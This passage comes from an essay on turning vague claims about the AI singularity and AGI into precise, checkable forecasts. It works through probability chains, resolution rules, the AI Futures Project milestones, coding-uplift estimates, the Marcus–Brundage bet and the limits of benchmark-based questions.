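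| Progress becomes ten times as fast, if AI does all AI research | 50% | 90% |
| Economic growth becomes explosive, if both of those happen | 50% | 90% |
| All three | 20% | 20% |

Ana and Ben agree only on the total. Ana thinks the most likely outcome, at 60 per cent, is that AI does all AI research but the three-step route never reaches explosive growth. Ben gives that outcome about 5 per cent, and thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that people will still be doing some of the research in 2035.

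The same news should therefore affect them very differently.

| News | Ana's new total | Ben's new total |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over all AI research | 25% | 81% |
| AI takes over all AI research, and progress becomes ten times as fast | 50% | 90% |
| Useful experiments turn out to need ever more chips, so both cut the chance of a tenfold speed-up to 20% | 8% | 4.5% |
| Robots start to build factories without people, so both put the last step at 90% | 36% | 20% |

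If AI took over all AI research in 2028, Ben's estimate would quadruple and Ana's would hardly move, because she already expected it. Someone who knew only their totals might accuse her of ignoring the evidence. Ben should watch the share of research that AI does, while Ana would learn more from estimates of the returns to research and from how quickly robots improve.

Chalmers's argument, which has separate premises for AI, AI+ and AI++, can be treated the same way. But splitting a forecast into premises helps only if the list includes the ones people disagree about. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society depend largely on three questions that aren't technical: whether intelligence can be non-biological, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and what path technology follows over the long run. Ben's 25 per cent might come from a general distrust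 of ten-year forecasts. If so, Ana would not change his mind by showing him another year of rising benchmark scores.

### One public statement as three claims

Take Altman's remark in December that "we are on the eve of the singularity". A checkable version, based on what else he said in that interview about self-improvement, new inventions and the common cold, might read:

1. By 31 December 2028, AI will do at least 95 per cent of OpenAI's research and development with only high-level human supervision. An outside assessor will measure this by the method Anthropic published in September 2026.
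2. In some 12-month period that ends by 31 December 2029, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index will rise by at least 60 points, four times the 2026 pace.
3. By 31 December 2035, the US Food and Drug Administration will approve a drug or vaccine that an AI designed and that prevented at least 90 per cent of colds in a large trial.

Altman did not choose these dates or thresholds and might reject them all. But if he said that the first claim was too strong, or that 2028 was too early, people would learn more about what he expects than they did from his original remark.

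Any one of the claims could come true without the others. AI might do nearly all the research without making it much faster, and a cure for colds could arrive in a decade when AI progress had otherwise stalled. The word "designed" is a weak point in the third claim, because people and AI will probably share the design work.

### Questions with rules for settling them

Forecasting sites deal with weak points like this by writing resolution rules, which specify in advance who will decide the answer and how. *What will be the best normalized score achieved* was a prediction market on RE-Bench, a set of tests of AI research engineering. Its rules specified which organisation's figure would count, put any score exactly on a boundary into the higher band, and excluded AI systems with "unfair advantages" over the people tested. Anyone can apply the first two rules by looking up a number, but someone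 has to judge what counts as an unfair advantage and might have to decide whether an AI may make a thousand attempts.

Khoja's forecasts in *AI and Its Consequences* come with dates and probabilities. One gave a 90 per cent chance that, by the end of March 2027, AI agents would succeed at least half the time at software tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR settled that forecast months early with a figure of up to 27 hours. The wording allowed METR's results "and/or other publicly available evaluations", so a closer result could have led to an argument about whose tests to use.

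*2025 in AI predictions* shows that some wordings are much easier to grade than others. One forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve any of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics during 2025. The verdict was simply "False". Musk's prediction that AI would probably be "smarter than any single human" got "Mostly false", with a note that AI's uneven abilities made the prediction difficult to judge.

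Even a concrete prediction can depend on facts that outsiders can't check. In *Hurtling through 2026*, the forecaster had asked whether AI could make a passable two-hour visual novel (a simple story game) from a one-paragraph prompt. Two AI models rated this as probably achieved, because an online shop was selling games advertised as almost entirely AI-made. The forecaster suspected that people had put much more than a paragraph of work into them, but playing the games couldn't confirm this because only the makers knew how they had made them.

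### The milestones of the AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mostly abandons the term "AGI" and forecasts a series of milestones instead.

| Milestone | What the AI must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Keep an AI company's coding going, without any human coders, as fast as human coders could without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Automate all AI research, choosing and interpreting experiments as well as the company's best researcher |
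| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Surpass the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median one |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | Automate 95 per cent of US remote jobs, after three months of preparation with a large tech company's resources |
| Artificial superintelligence | Do those jobs while surpassing the best people by twice the gap between the best and the median professional |

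These definitions separate abilities that "AGI" combines, such as writing code and deciding which experiments are worth doing. They are also thought experiments. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the Automated Coder as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. No company is likely to face that choice, so somebody will have to estimate what the company would have done.

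The milestones also need a link to something measurable. The group first used METR's time horizon, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Defining a milestone precisely also does not make its date more certain. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that one of the model's 33 settings, the one for how the time horizon grows, could by itself move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

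In August 2026 the group added a measure that is easier to connect to the milestone. Coding uplift is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

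Kokotajlo thought the current uplift might be as low as 1.04. Starting from that value, the same calculation gives about 44 months and a date in 2030. A critic can see all three numbers and say which one they think is wrong.

The group also found that its supplementary notes implied the forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, while some of the forecasters had been assuming no such slowdown. It decided that all its forecasts would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible.

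*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) repeats that condition. It forecasts that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Until then, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The milestone's definition had stayed the same, so readers can tell that the forecasters changed their minds about the date and not about the event. But the post's headline says only that "the intelligence explosion" looks likely to happen in 2027, leaving out both the definition and the condition.

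If 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the forecasters could blame Anthropic's six-week delay or some later pause and say the condition wasn't met. They could prevent that argument by saying now how long a delay has to be, and at how many companies, to count as substantial.

### Years of progress and rounds of improvement

Some forecasters measure acceleration in years of progress per year. Ord, for example, describes a decade of "human-only progress" each year. This unit is easy to understand and implies nothing about infinity or superintelligence, but its meaning depends heavily on the baseline chosen for a normal year of progress.

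At METR's older doubling time of seven months, a decade contains about 17 doublings, which multiply the time horizon by about 145,000. At the 2026 doubling time of 3.6 months, it contains about 33, which multiply the time horizon by about 11 billion. Two people who both expect "ten years of progress in one year" could mean time horizons that differ by a factor of about 75,000. Neither pace reflects human work alone, since AI was already helping with some of the research.

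The same unit is useful for grading old forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared events with their own scenario and found that progress on its measurable predictions was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Averaging over single predictions instead of categories gave 75 per cent. They could make this comparison only because the scenario contained so many concrete numbers.

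Ord suggests that governments could require leading labs to report their generation times, especially those for pretraining and for later reinforcement learning. Doubling times can't replace these reports. If every generation takes six months and three successive generations bring twofold, fourfold and sixteenfold gains, the doubling time falls from six months to three and then to six weeks. Someone watching only the doubling time might wrongly think the generations were getting shorter.

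The proposal would need to specify which loop to measure, because a lab runs several loops of very different lengths and could otherwise report whichever figure it preferred. A workable rule might be to count the days from when one model starts helping with research to when its successor starts.

### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They described four tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as work for experts and four as a test of the very best people:

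- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film, answer questions about a new novel, write accurate short biographies and obituaries, and learn almost any new video game within hours.
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- **The very best people:** write Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays, make Nobel-calibre discoveries, and turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

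If AI falls short, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If it succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. At those odds, Brundage would need to be 91 per cent confident to break even. In early 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17 per cent chance. But both men promised to donate their own sum whoever wins, so the result only decides who picks the charities. That makes the odds weaker evidence of what either man believes.

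The bet made the meaning of "general" intelligence much more explicit. Both men agreed beforehand that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but that ten unrelated systems would not count. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. They also agreed that a task counts if AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried. That rule is fair because few companies want an AI that writes obituaries, but the judges may have to decide whether AI could do a task they have never seen it do.

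Marcus and Brundage soon had to revise the wording. They added that the obituaries should match those in the New York Times. The mathematician Daniel Litt objected to the task about "arbitrary" proofs, so they narrowed it to 20 papers whose proofs rely on results already in computer-checked libraries, or on a limited number of extra pages. They said they would announce that number later.

The criteria that refer to prizes are harder to fix. Three of the tasks are prize-level and AI can fail only two tasks overall, so Brundage can win only if AI completes at least one of those three. A commenter on the bet thought such achievements were closer to superintelligence than to AGI. It's also unclear what counts as a Nobel-calibre discovery. AI solved several long-standing mathematical problems in 2026, but there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the judges will have to decide whether those results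 can be compared to Nobel-winning work. Marcus counted at most two tasks completed by the summer of 2026, but he is a party to the bet, so his count isn't a ruling.

### Where precision stops helping

A forecasting question can have a clear answer without measuring what it was meant to measure. The market *When will there be an AGI for most tasks I care about?* defined AGI as an AI that could do more than five tasks on its creator's personal list. The creator followed that rule and resolved the market "yes" for 2025, but few people would accept the result as the arrival of AGI. *AI 2027* had a milder version of this problem when it used one survey to track public attention to AI. The survey showed no progress, but the AI Futures Project thought AI had obviously become more prominent and wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure.

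Bets on benchmarks have the same weakness. According to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, two sceptics offered even odds that at most one of a short list of events would happen by 2026. The list included a score above 80 per cent on every part of an exam-style test and a training run that used $1 billion of hardware. The market gave them an 8 per cent chance of winning. But losing the bet would not prove the sceptics wrong about AGI, because AI can pass exams and companies can spend heavily on it while AGI is still decades away.

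A test also becomes less useful as models master it. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* notes that METR's older set had only 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few hard tasks left, the set could barely distinguish one strong model from another. Forecasters may also misjudge how quickly models will master a test. Many expected scores on a popular coding test to approach 90 per cent by the end of 2025, because scores usually rise quickly at that stage, but they stopped near 80 per cent, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found slightly puzzling. A ten-year forecast should specify what will replace its test when models master it.

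A chain of probabilities can mislead by leaving out other routes to the same outcome. Ana and Ben's 20 per cent covers only explosive growth that follows a tenfold speed-up in AI progress. Suppose both also give explosive growth a 20 per cent chance if AI does all AI research without that speed-up, and a 5 per cent chance if people still do some of it. Their totals, which matched when only the first route was counted, become 29 per cent for Ana and about 25 per cent for Ben.

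Lifland made this kind of correction to the AI Futures Project's own model in its December 2025 forecast. The model gave a 43 per cent chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under three years. He raised that to 60 per cent, largely because the model left out AI's effects on chip design, chip manufacturing and the wider economy.

Long chains also magnify the effect of caution. Ten steps at 95 per cent each give 60 per cent overall, and ten at 90 per cent give 35 per cent. Someone who lowers each step's probability slightly to be safe changes the overall forecast a lot without any evidence for the change.

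No finite stretch of data can confirm or rule out a mathematical singularity beyond the measured range, so a precise forecast has to stop at some stated level. Ord still counts high measured returns to research as limited evidence for an explosion, and would also look at how those returns are changing and how far generation times can fall. But near the boundary between the kinds of growth, tiny differences determine which kind occurs, and measurements of AI capability are far too rough to detect them.

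### Keeping the word as a label

Sandberg notes that some critics would drop the word altogether because it causes so much confusion, but there is a reasonable case for keeping it in a smaller role. The AI Futures Project avoids "AGI" in precise work but still uses it to refer loosely to the whole set of milestones. Forecasters could likewise use "the singularity" for a family of scenarios in which AI changes the world very quickly, without predicting which one will happen.

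A loose label is useful because nobody can list every scenario in advance, and people need a name for the subject while they work out the details. Lifland made a related point about *AI 2027* in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast. He said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but detailed ones are valuable even when each is unlikely. A worry may also be justified before the person who has it can define it.

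Dropping the word might also achieve less than its critics hope. Many writers on AI stopped using it because it sounded religious, but Fisher and Severini doubt that these writers dropped the assumptions too, and give Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as an example. "AGI" and "transformative AI" can hide just as many assumptions, and readers tend to be less suspicious of them than of "the singularity".

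The label causes problems when someone attaches a date or a probability to it, so anyone who does that should fill in the table. It does no harm in a book title or conference name.
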